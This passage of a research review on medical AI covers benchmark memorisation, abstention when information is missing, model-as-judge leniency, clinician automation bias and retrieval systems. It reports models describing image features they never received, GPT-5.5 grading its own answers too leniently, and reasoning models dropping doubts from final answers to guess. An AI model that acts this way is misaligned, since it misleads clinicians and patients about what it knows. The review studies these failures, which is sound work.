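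Many of the questions are available online, so the models may have been trained on them. The text is often only a question such as "What is the diagnosis?", so the list of options is the main clue. When the team replaced all four wrong options with ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the new wrong options were easy to rule out. The fall to 20% would make sense if GPT-5 had memorised particular lists of options or learned which of several related diagnoses is usually right in a quiz.

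In another version, the team replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". Choosing "Unknown" would be the honest response without an image, but GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. A model that never chose "Unknown" would guess from four options instead of five, which would raise its accuracy by about four percentage points. GPT-5 therefore probably treated "Unknown" as an option to eliminate. Accuracy also rose for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and GPT-4o, but fell slightly for o3.

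Some of the other results are less convincing. When GPT-5 answered without the image, reordering the options lowered its accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0%, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that it relies on the order. But the difference is only ten questions. With the image, GPT-5 got eight more questions right after the same change, which they attribute largely to chance.

They also swapped the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The model may have learned to link the question with its old answer, but the team acknowledges that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

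GPT-4o may have behaved best when the image was missing, although its accuracy of 3.4% was the lowest in the table. It frequently refused to answer, even though the instructions told it to reply only with an option, and the scoring counted each refusal as an error. A hospital that chose a model by accuracy alone would have ranked it last. Other models sometimes chose the right answer and, when asked to explain it, described features of an image they had never received.

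### Questions without a right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in exam questions with "none of the other answers" to test whether high scores reflect reasoning or patterns from the training data. A model that works through the case should find that none of the remaining diagnoses fits, but one that has only learned which answers tend to go with which symptoms would probably choose the next most familiar diagnosis.

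A July 2026 study, Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, applied a similar test to newer models. It used 300 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 200 shorter ones from MedMCQA. The instructions included a hint that the right answer might not be listed. The table shows how often the models chose correctly:

| Model | MedQA, unaltered | MedQA, right answer removed | MedMCQA, unaltered | MedMCQA, right answer removed |
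|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.3% | 84.3% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 92.0% | 90.7% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.3% | 92.3% | 87.5% | 75.0% |

Accuracy fell by 1 to 11 percentage points on MedQA and by 12 to 31 on MedMCQA. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the unaltered MedMCQA questions and the lowest after the right answer was removed. The altered questions are also harder, because choosing "none" means ruling out every other option, and in some questions a remaining option may be defensible. The drops therefore don't prove that the models rely on familiar patterns.

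Afrasyab also deleted the description of the patient and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." On MedQA, the models still chose a medical answer 9% to 22% of the time. On MedMCQA they did so 86% to 92% of the time, but many of those questions ask for a fact that doesn't depend on a patient, so they were answerable even without the description.

### Conversations cut short

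Patients don't supply a list of options, so Afrasyab's main test used 50 conversations from HealthBench, a public collection from OpenAI. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each conversation and collected a response from each of the four models. A response passed if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed appropriate uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. In one shortened message, a user asks for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression and says they are six weeks past the birth, with good support and no harmful thoughts. GPT-5.5 wrote a full plan, which counted as a failure, although nothing in the message shows that half of it is missing.

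Such cases can't be graded against an answer key, so the same four models also judged all 200 responses. GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own responses, while the other three judges passed 64% to 78% of them. GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other models. After Afrasyab adjusted for this leniency, GPT-5.5 still rated itself about ten percentage points too high, though with only 50 responses this could be chance. When only judges from other companies counted, the failure rate was 8% for Opus 4.8, 21% for Grok 4.3, 30% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Gemini model is smaller and cheaper than the others, so its last place is weak evidence of how Google's best models would perform.

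Two independent clinicians then graded 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written each one or how the judges had graded it. The model judges passed between 66% (Grok 4.3) and 84% (GPT-5.5) of these, while the clinicians passed 52% and 70%. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. Agreement among the judges was weak evidence that a response was acceptable, since the stricter clinician failed about a quarter of the 31 responses that all four had passed.

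The clinicians disagreed with each other on 13 of the 50 responses. Afrasyab suggests that they may have had different policies. One doctor might ask questions before giving any advice, while another might give conditional advice and point out what is still unknown. A hospital that uses a model to grade another model's caution should therefore decide which policy it wants, then have its own clinicians check a sample of the grades.

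The test's main weakness is how it shortened messages. Many stopped mid-word, which resembles a lost connection more than a patient who forgets to mention a drug. The 50 graded responses were to 33 different messages, 24 of which were cut off this way. Fourteen could still be answered, and seven asked for help with rewriting or administration rather than a clinical decision. Judges and clinicians disagreed mostly about responses to the cut-off messages. The judges passed an average of 74% of these 38 responses, while the stricter clinician passed 42%. For the other 12 responses, the figures were 79% and 83%, but 12 is too few to be conclusive.

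The test also didn't apply the same criterion to the full conversations for comparison. A model that ended every response with a clarifying question would pass every time, whether or not anything was missing. The 50 conversations were the first in the collection, not a random sample. Afrasyab founded the company that funded the study, judged which cuts had removed important facts, and joined the two clinicians in grading. The comparison with the stricter clinician doesn't depend on Afrasyab's grades.

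### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, tested whether 20 models would decline to answer more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A response counted as abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for instance by asking for the weight.

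The models abstained almost every time on one dataset of questions with no known answer, but almost never on MediQ, a medical dataset. Size made little difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstaining about equally often on average. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The exact rates are uncertain because the small language model that graded the responses agreed with human graders only 88% of the time. Grading errors at that rate could have turned good performance on MediQ into a score near zero only if they were concentrated there.

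Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before a final answer, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that the extra training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The intermediate steps often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Allowing more steps made answers to ordinary questions more accurate, but abstention stayed the same or got worse.

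The team suspects that models guess because of the rewards used in training. If a model earns one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I can't tell" earns nothing. Training then favours guessing, however weak the evidence is.

Some evidence suggests the same problem occurs with patients' histories. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the histories went from 100% to 20% complete, the share of cases in which a model recognised that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. Their paper is an argument against letting language models assess patients unsupervised, and eight of its 13 authors work for a company, Atman Labs.

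Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured detection and abstention separately. They checked whether a model's intermediate steps mentioned that information was missing, and whether its final answer declined to commit. They then tried three remedies on two openly available models:

- An instruction told the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information.
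- Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, rewarded the model for declining unanswerable questions.
- In "judge-then-solve", the model learned to begin by writing a verdict on whether the question was answerable. If the verdict was no, it had to stop and decline.

| Remedy | DeepSeek, gap detected | DeepSeek, declined | Qwen, gap detected | Qwen, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
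| None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Instruction | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Judge-then-solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

Without a remedy, both models detected about half of the gaps, and they still answered more than half of the questions where they had detected one. A simple instruction worked about as well as reinforcement learning on its own. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that an instruction helped, without making models decline many more answerable questions. With judge-then-solve, the models rarely answered after detecting a gap. But Qwen still missed 27% of the gaps, no better than with the instruction, and a rule about what to do after detection can't help with those. Qwen's detection rate after reinforcement learning is uncertain because the paper gives it as 77.8% in the text and 69.4% in the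 table.

The rewards determine how sure a model should be that information is missing before it declines to answer. In the main part of the scheme, declining an unanswerable question earned 1 point and answering it earned 0. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0, and declining lost 1. For a model that gets 90% of answerable questions right, declining has the higher expected score only if the chance that information is missing is above about 66%. Without the penalty for declining, the threshold would be 47%. A developer who considers unsupported medical advice especially harmful could lower the threshold further.

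With judge-then-solve, the DeepSeek model also declined 7.6% of answerable questions, and its share of right answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. If 100 of 1,000 questions lacked essential information, the model would decline about 88 of them, compared with 19 without judge-then-solve. It would also decline about 68 of the 900 answerable ones. Declining answerable questions might be acceptable if the model then asks for more information, but less so if it sends the user away.

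These rates combine mathematical and medical questions, and the training questions were mainly mathematical. A missing number in a math problem is probably easier to detect than a symptom nobody mentioned, so the remedies may work less well on patient cases.

### Facts lost in conversation

Researchers decided what to leave out in all these tests, but in ordinary use the person asking decides, often without knowing what matters. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations with chatbots, describes a user who asked how to lower a laboratory value. The user mentioned only later that a clinician had called the result genetic and said nothing could be done about it.

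A randomised trial led by the University of Oxford measured how much accuracy language models lose when people use them. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The trial used three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, from the company Cohere. According to *Study* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, they recognised the condition 94.9% of the time when they received the scenarios directly, but picked the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, only 56.3% of the time.

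The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Some discussed them with one of the models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mainly internet searches. People using the models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group, but the trial doesn't show that the models made people's decisions worse.

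Participants had the whole scenario in writing, but they often left out details or got them wrong when describing it to the models. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), participants often didn't know what information the models needed.

The models also responded differently to similar descriptions. Two participants described a brain bleed with the same symptoms, except that one reported the "worst headache ever" and the other a "terrible" headache. The model correctly told the first to go to hospital but wrongly told the second to lie down in a dark room. The difference in wording is somewhat informative, because a sudden headache that is the worst of someone's life is a recognised warning sign of a brain bleed. But the second description still included a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and a doctor would have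 asked how the headache began.

Sivanathan and colleagues note that the models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but participants didn't include it in their final decisions. The responses also frequently mixed good and bad recommendations, and participants had to work out which to follow.

CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that users appeared to cause about half of the mistakes. The researchers examined only around 30 conversations in detail, so if the estimate comes from those, it could easily be off by 18 percentage points. Fixing one part of the exchange would not be enough. Suppose the models mentioned the right condition in 60% of conversations and participants kept it in 57% of those, which gives roughly the observed 34%. If participants had told the models everything and the models had mentioned the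 right condition 95% of the time, keeping it in 57% of those conversations would give only 54%.

Better conversations would help less with the choice of action, because the models' choice was correct in only 56.3% of cases even with the full scenario.

Real patients might do better or worse than the participants. They know their own symptoms and can answer follow-up questions about them, but nobody gives them a written summary of the relevant facts. The models in the trial are also old. OpenAI told reporters that it has retired its model used in the trial and that its current models are much better at health questions, citing internal data. A model that answers complete questions better would still lack the facts that users leave out. A model that asks for those facts might get them, but measuring the benefit would take another trial with people, because the models' own scores on the full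 scenarios did not predict how badly the conversations would go.

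## What clinicians do when the record is not enough

A doctor with an incomplete record can look for medical knowledge in a guideline or journal. They can look for facts about the patient by asking questions, doing an examination, ordering a test or phoning another hospital. They can also ask a colleague. One of these may not substitute for another, even though people often call them all "looking it up".

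Suppose again that patient B's first measurement is 2 and nobody took the second. The medical literature could help a doctor decide whether the weights (1, 1) or (2, 0) describe the risk better, but only a test or another hospital's record can show that B's second value is −2. Until someone obtains that value, even a well-read doctor has the same reason as the model to assume 1.8. A colleague could help with either problem, depending on whether they know the literature or the patient.

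### Questions that doctors don't pursue

The search for medical knowledge is the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask doctors after each visit what they wanted to know. *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (2014) systematically reviews 72 such studies. In 11 of them, researchers collected 7,012 questions through short interviews. Clinicians raised an average of 0.57 questions per patient, pursued 51% of them, and found answers to 78% of those they pursued. For every 100 patients, clinicians therefore raised about 57 questions and left about 34 unanswered.

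Clinicians mostly gave up on questions because they lacked time or doubted that a useful answer existed. The share of abandoned questions that had an easy answer is therefore probably lower than 78%, since people tend to pursue the questions that look promising. The review covers studies up to May 2011, but it found that the pattern had barely changed over time, even as online sources became common. *Clinical questions in primary care* (Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues, 2022) still describes clinicians as searching for answers to fewer than half of their questions and rarely using evidence-based sources.

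Clinicians who search for information need it quickly. *Point-of-care knowledge-based resource needs of clinicians* (Ellsworth, Homan and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey at the Mayo Clinic, which found that most searches took place where staff were treating patients, very soon after they saw the patient, and used sources that summarise the evidence. These summaries are useful for common problems but are less likely to cover an unusual combination of findings.

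In the 2014 review, 34% of the questions were about drug treatment and 24% were about the possible causes of a symptom or test result. These are largely questions of medical knowledge, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often a doctor who phones another hospital gets the record, or how often a colleague's opinion corrects a diagnosis. To study outside records, researchers could compare what the doctor knew with the patient's insurance claims. To study second opinions, they would have to record the diagnosis before and after the conversation, then follow the patient to find out whether any change made the diagnosis better or worse.

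Interviews also count only the questions that occurred to the doctor. If a record lacks a diagnosis that a cardiologist elsewhere made, a doctor reading it has no more reason than a model to suspect a gap, but the patient may mention the cardiologist to the doctor.

### The broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overruling a formula. A formula predicts that a man will probably go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, however accurate it has been, because the leg isn't among its inputs and broken legs are too rare to have affected its past results.

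The broken-leg case is easy because nobody doubts that the leg is broken, and nearly everybody with a freshly broken leg stays at home. Medical facts are seldom so clear. Research on clinical judgement suggests that people make too many exceptions, overriding the formula when it would have been right. In his book, Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians and statistical methods, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites a large body of later work in which people reliably do worse than even simple statistical models.

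Both sides can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, ten of them about people with a broken leg. It gets those ten wrong and 80% of the other 990 right, for a total of 792 correct predictions. An observer who overrules it only for the ten broken legs raises the total to 802. Another observer also overrules it for 90 people who the observer wrongly believes have a broken leg. Those 90 changes correct 18 errors but create 72 new ones, so the total falls to 748.

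Clinicians who overrule a formula need to be right about which cases are exceptions. Overruling its yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy on average only if more than half of the overruled predictions are wrong. Comparisons of average accuracy can't show whether clinicians have this skill. Clinicians who spot ten real exceptions among 1,000 cases can still have lower average accuracy than the formula if they do slightly worse on the rest.

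### A test for information the model lacks

Alur and colleagues developed a statistical test for this skill. It checks whether doctors' decisions contain information about the outcome that no model could get from a given set of inputs.

An expert can have such information and still be less accurate than a model. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is the sum of two facts, X and U. The model sees only X, while the expert sees both but uses them crudely, noting only whether each is positive or negative:

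outcome = X + U + noise, expert's prediction = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

Suppose there is no noise, and X and U are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations of 3 and 1. The model predicts X and has an average squared error of 1, while the expert's is about 5.6. But the expert knows whether U is positive. Adding 0.8 to the model's prediction when U is positive, and subtracting 0.8 when it isn't, would cut the model's error to 0.36. A hospital that replaced the expert for being less accurate would lose that information.

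The test has four steps:

1. The researchers pair up patients whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. They count the errors in the doctors' actual decisions.
3. For each pair, they toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two patients' decisions, and then count the errors again.
4. They repeat the third step many times and calculate how often the swapped decisions did as well as the real ones, with ties settled at random.

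Researchers can test whether doctors use information missing from a model's inputs by swapping the doctors' decisions between patients whose inputs are identical. If the doctors know nothing useful beyond those inputs, the swapped decisions should match or beat the real ones about half the time. If they almost never do, the doctors must be distinguishing between patients who look the same to the model.

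The team applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A doctor had to admit each patient or send them home. Doctors usually make this decision with the help of the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, including haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient fainted. The score does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. This may be missing from the patient's record too, but a doctor can ask.

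A patient counted as needing admission if they received urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be admitted within 30 days. About 42% did. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score:

| Decision | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
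|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule makes the most correct decisions, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed to stay. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 is more realistic. For every 1,000 patients, it would spare about 50 an unnecessary admission and miss about four more who needed one.

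The doctors still clearly passed the test. Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs. In 956 pairs, swapping the two decisions made no difference, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 44, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one had needed admission. They admitted the right patient in 42 of these pairs. The chance of doing that well by tossing coins is less than one in ten billion.

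No model restricted to the nine inputs could make these distinctions, but they affected few patients. Random choices in the 44 pairs would have produced 44 errors on average. The doctors made four, so the additional information prevented about 40 errors among 2,000 patients, a gain of two percentage points in accuracy. By comparison, the rule with a threshold of 1 was five points more accurate than the doctors overall. In this hospital system, doctors seem to have recognised genuine exceptions that the nine inputs did not capture, but also admitted many patients who could have gone home.

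The result has some weaknesses. An admitted patient is more likely to receive urgent treatment simply because specialists are there to give it, and the treatment makes the admission count as correct. Sending the same patient home would also have counted as correct if the patient had recovered. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited because a separate specialist decides on treatment and the data show who was later readmitted. They acknowledge, however, that the test doesn't account for decisions that affect outcomes. Readmissions to unconnected hospitals could also be missing from the data.

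The doctors' additional information may also have been in the record. The test covers only the score's nine inputs, and a model that used age, drugs and previous illnesses might have made some of the same distinctions. The test is hard to extend to such a model because it needs patients with matching inputs, and no two patients in the Boston intensive-care data are likely to share all 3,648 numbers. A patient like B has no match even with two inputs, so the test can't show whether doctors do better than a model on the most unusual patients.

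### Clinicians and unusual patients

A clinician's experience is a partial sample too. Doctors see the patients who come to their hospital, and they often don't learn what happened to those who later went elsewhere. The emergency doctor in Rastall's essay who mistakes a stroke for an inner-ear problem may never learn of the mistake, and would then remember the case as a correct diagnosis.

The latest evidence on difficult cases comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment using a model that gave good advice on treating sepsis overall but did badly on complex cases. From October to December 2025, 247 physicians took part, and the analysis includes 228 of them. Each physician read four to six written complex cases and decided how to support each patient's circulation. They received one of three types of advice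 from the model on all but one randomly chosen case.

Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). The model and the physicians therefore did poorly with the same patients. A physician who doesn't know the right treatment can reject bad advice only by luck or general suspicion, so handing complex cases from the model to a physician wouldn't make the decisions reliable.

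A *Nature Medicine* study from August 2026 tested clinicians and laypeople on medical images. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that AI was more accurate than people when the signs of disease were subtle, and people were more accurate when an image contained atypical features or something irrelevant. A person can see that an irrelevant object has nothing to do with the disease even if they have never seen that object in a medical image. Clinicians can't identify irrelevant information this easily in a complex sepsis case.

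### Keeping or abandoning the right answer

A doctor may change a correct answer after seeing a model's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), 46 physicians answered questions unaided and then with help from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of the gain may come from having a second look at the questions.

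When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35.4% of the time.

Physicians were much more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when it came with a citation. They adopted 77% of right answers with a supporting citation and 34% of those without one. They resisted 92% of wrong answers without a citation but only 35% of those with one. The study sorted answers by whether they had a citation, so the wrong answers with citations may also have been more plausible in other ways. Still, a busy doctor would use a citation to decide whether to trust an answer.

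These rates can be used to estimate what happens with unfamiliar patients. Suppose physicians alone are right about 60 of every 100 patients, familiar or not. The model is right about 90 of 100 familiar patients and 40 of 100 unfamiliar ones. If the model's errors are unrelated to the physicians', and physicians change their answer only when the two disagree, the number of correct final answers would be:

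| Advice | 100 familiar patients | 100 unfamiliar patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Without citations | 72 | 63 |
| With citations | 84 | 49 |

Advice with citations is the best option for familiar patients but the worst for unfamiliar ones. A hospital that measured only average results across all patients would probably miss this, because most of its patients are familiar. Actual results for unfamiliar patients could be even worse if physicians and the model tend to make the same errors, because then neither starts with the right answer.

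Clinicians also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. In the same study, they had rejected a correct answer from the model in more than a third of the cases they got wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that ten of 57 studies described over-reliance or a similar bias, while others described clinicians dismissing alerts or losing trust after seeing a few errors. A general warning to be sceptical would reduce over-reliance but lead clinicians to reject more good advice.

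### Training, warnings and explanations

Teaching doctors about AI doesn't make them immune to its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, which about 70% of them did. Physicians given suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free ones. Some of that difference comes from the benefit of good advice, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice.

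A warning about the particular case seems more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. A randomly chosen group saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they also saw a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

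The traffic light can help only if the three models detect the error. Errors inserted on purpose may be easier to detect than errors a model makes itself, which other models might also make. In Afrasyab's test with shortened conversations, four models all approved some responses that a clinician marked as failing.

Developers often suggest explanations as a remedy, such as a heatmap marking the part of an X-ray on which a prediction depends, but the evidence is mixed. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in December 2023, clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from a model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a standard model with explanations raised their accuracy by just over four percentage points, while a deliberately biased model with explanations lowered it by about nine. If both effects held in practice,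 a tool whose predictions were biased for more than about a third of patients would do more harm than good. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises this and other trials, notes that the explanations did not eliminate the harm.

Heatmaps worked better in a study of radiologists by Pesapane and colleagues. They roughly halved how often readers followed wrong AI advice, to 32 of 180 readings (17.8%), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. In the August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, by contrast, clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. Explanations written by a language model increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague explanations more convincing. Part of the difference may be that a radiologist can check a misplaced heatmap against the image, while a fluent paragraph gives a doctor less to check.

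Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, apparently about the same *Nature Medicine* study, reports that clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. A hospital could require doctors to enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This would take time, and lack of time is already one of the main reasons doctors leave questions unanswered.

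Experience offers some protection, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that readers rated correctly depended on the suggestion:

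| Readers' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. Real systems that had passed a hospital's checks would presumably make fewer errors than this simulated one, but each error could be harder to catch, because a reader who rarely sees a wrong suggestion has less reason to look for one.

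A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging, gave trainee radiologists wrong risk estimates. The trainees changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. Measuring only whether trainees classified the images correctly would have missed most of the harm.

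Adding a doctor does not necessarily improve on the AI alone. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 did well by itself, but access to it did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone.

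Most of these experiments used written cases or single images, so the clinicians couldn't examine the patient, order another test or ask about blood thinners. The results are good evidence that clinicians often miss a model's error when they rely on judgement alone, but weak evidence about clinicians who can look for the missing fact. In the bleeding study, doctors could question real patients, and they did distinguish between patients with identical scores. But the study doesn't show whether they would have kept to those decisions after seeing a confident but wrong prediction from a model. A trial could answer this by showing doctors a model's predictions for real patients, letting them investigate as usual, and counting how often they obtained a fact that the model lacked and changed the decision because of it.

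## Deployed models that can look things up

A clinician can look up medical knowledge, gather more facts about the patient or ask a colleague. Whether a deployed model can do any of this depends mostly on the software around it. Models that accept only a fixed set of inputs can't, but language models can do some of it if developers connect them to a search engine, a record system or the patient.

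### Fixed-input models and their updates

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe medicine's early models as built for a predefined input, outcome and clinical setting. Epic's sepsis score still works this way. Its parameters are fixed, nurses can't enter information outside its list of variables, and it can output only a score, not a question.

Developers can update such a model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction models as medical devices, and a significant change normally requires a new application. A developer can include a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will test them, and how they could affect benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without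 applying again. A plan might allow retraining every six months on recent patients, provided that performance on a fixed test set doesn't fall.

An update comes too late for the patient whose case exposed the problem, because developers must know the outcome before they can train on it. It may not help the next such patient much either. If one in 10,000 patients resembles B and the developer retrains on 20,000 new patients, the model gains about two examples. If both died, that would fit a risk of 98%, but two patients with a risk of 50% would also both die a quarter of the time. Retraining also can't supply B's second measurement if nobody took it.

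### What other systems can consult

An agent is a language model that can take actions through other software, such as querying a database, and that receives the result before choosing its next action. The table compares agents and other systems by what they can consult:

| System | Medical knowledge | Facts about the patient | A colleague's opinion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-input model | No | Only the listed variables | No | Epic's sepsis score |
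| Language model with literature search | Yes | Only what the user enters | No | OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians |
| Language model connected to a record system | Only with a separate search tool | Whatever the record contains and the agent may read | Can create a referral, if permitted | Tools built into hospital record software |
| Language model that asks questions and orders tests | Only with a separate search tool | Yes, if someone answers or does the test | Simulated colleagues only | MAI-DxO, a research system |

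The first three kinds are in clinical use. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) write in *Medmarks* that clinicians have begun to use language models in routine work, through public chatbots and tools inside record software. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on published cases, not in patient care.

### Retrieving medical knowledge

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe how a standard retrieval system works:

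1. Developers choose documents, such as guidelines and journal articles, and split them into short passages.
2. A program turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The program turns the user's question into a vector too, and selects the passages whose vectors are most similar.
4. The software adds these passages to the language model's input, and the model writes an answer.

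The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector p:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

If q is (1, 2), a passage at (2, 3) has a similarity of 0.99 and one at (3, −1) has 0.14, so the program would select the first. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers. A high similarity means a passage covers related subjects, but not that it answers the question. A long case history mentions many subjects, so the closest passage may be about a detail that doesn't matter.

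Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answer 200 questions with and without 16 retrieved passages, and asked 18 medical experts to check each stage. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers without any factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The larger fall is only 12 answers, so chance may explain part of it. On the full set of exam questions, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama.

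Much of the problem was that the search returned irrelevant passages. Only 22% of the passages were relevant. The search found nothing relevant for 31% of all questions and for 37% of exam-style questions, which contain long case histories.

GPT-4o also cited only about half of the relevant passages it had, and Llama about a quarter. GPT-4o's answers cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones. Statements with irrelevant citations were still correct 95% of the time for GPT-4o, but only 86% for Llama. A citation is therefore poor evidence that a source supports the answer, which matters because physicians are much more likely to accept a wrong answer if it has a citation.

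*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found a similar mix of errors in a system that searches pages of medical documents. In 36% of the system's wrong answers, the search found no relevant page, and in another 20%, a later filtering step discarded a relevant page. The model misinterpreted a relevant page in 30% of the wrong answers, and in 15%, a reworded search was no longer about the original subject. One person assigned the causes, so the exact shares are uncertain.

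Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. A filter, trained on the experts' judgements, removed irrelevant passages. The system also searched again, using the model's first answer as the new query. With 16 passages, Llama's accuracy on five sets of questions was:

| Questions | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | Retrieval with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
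| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 58.3% | 62.8% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 20.6% |

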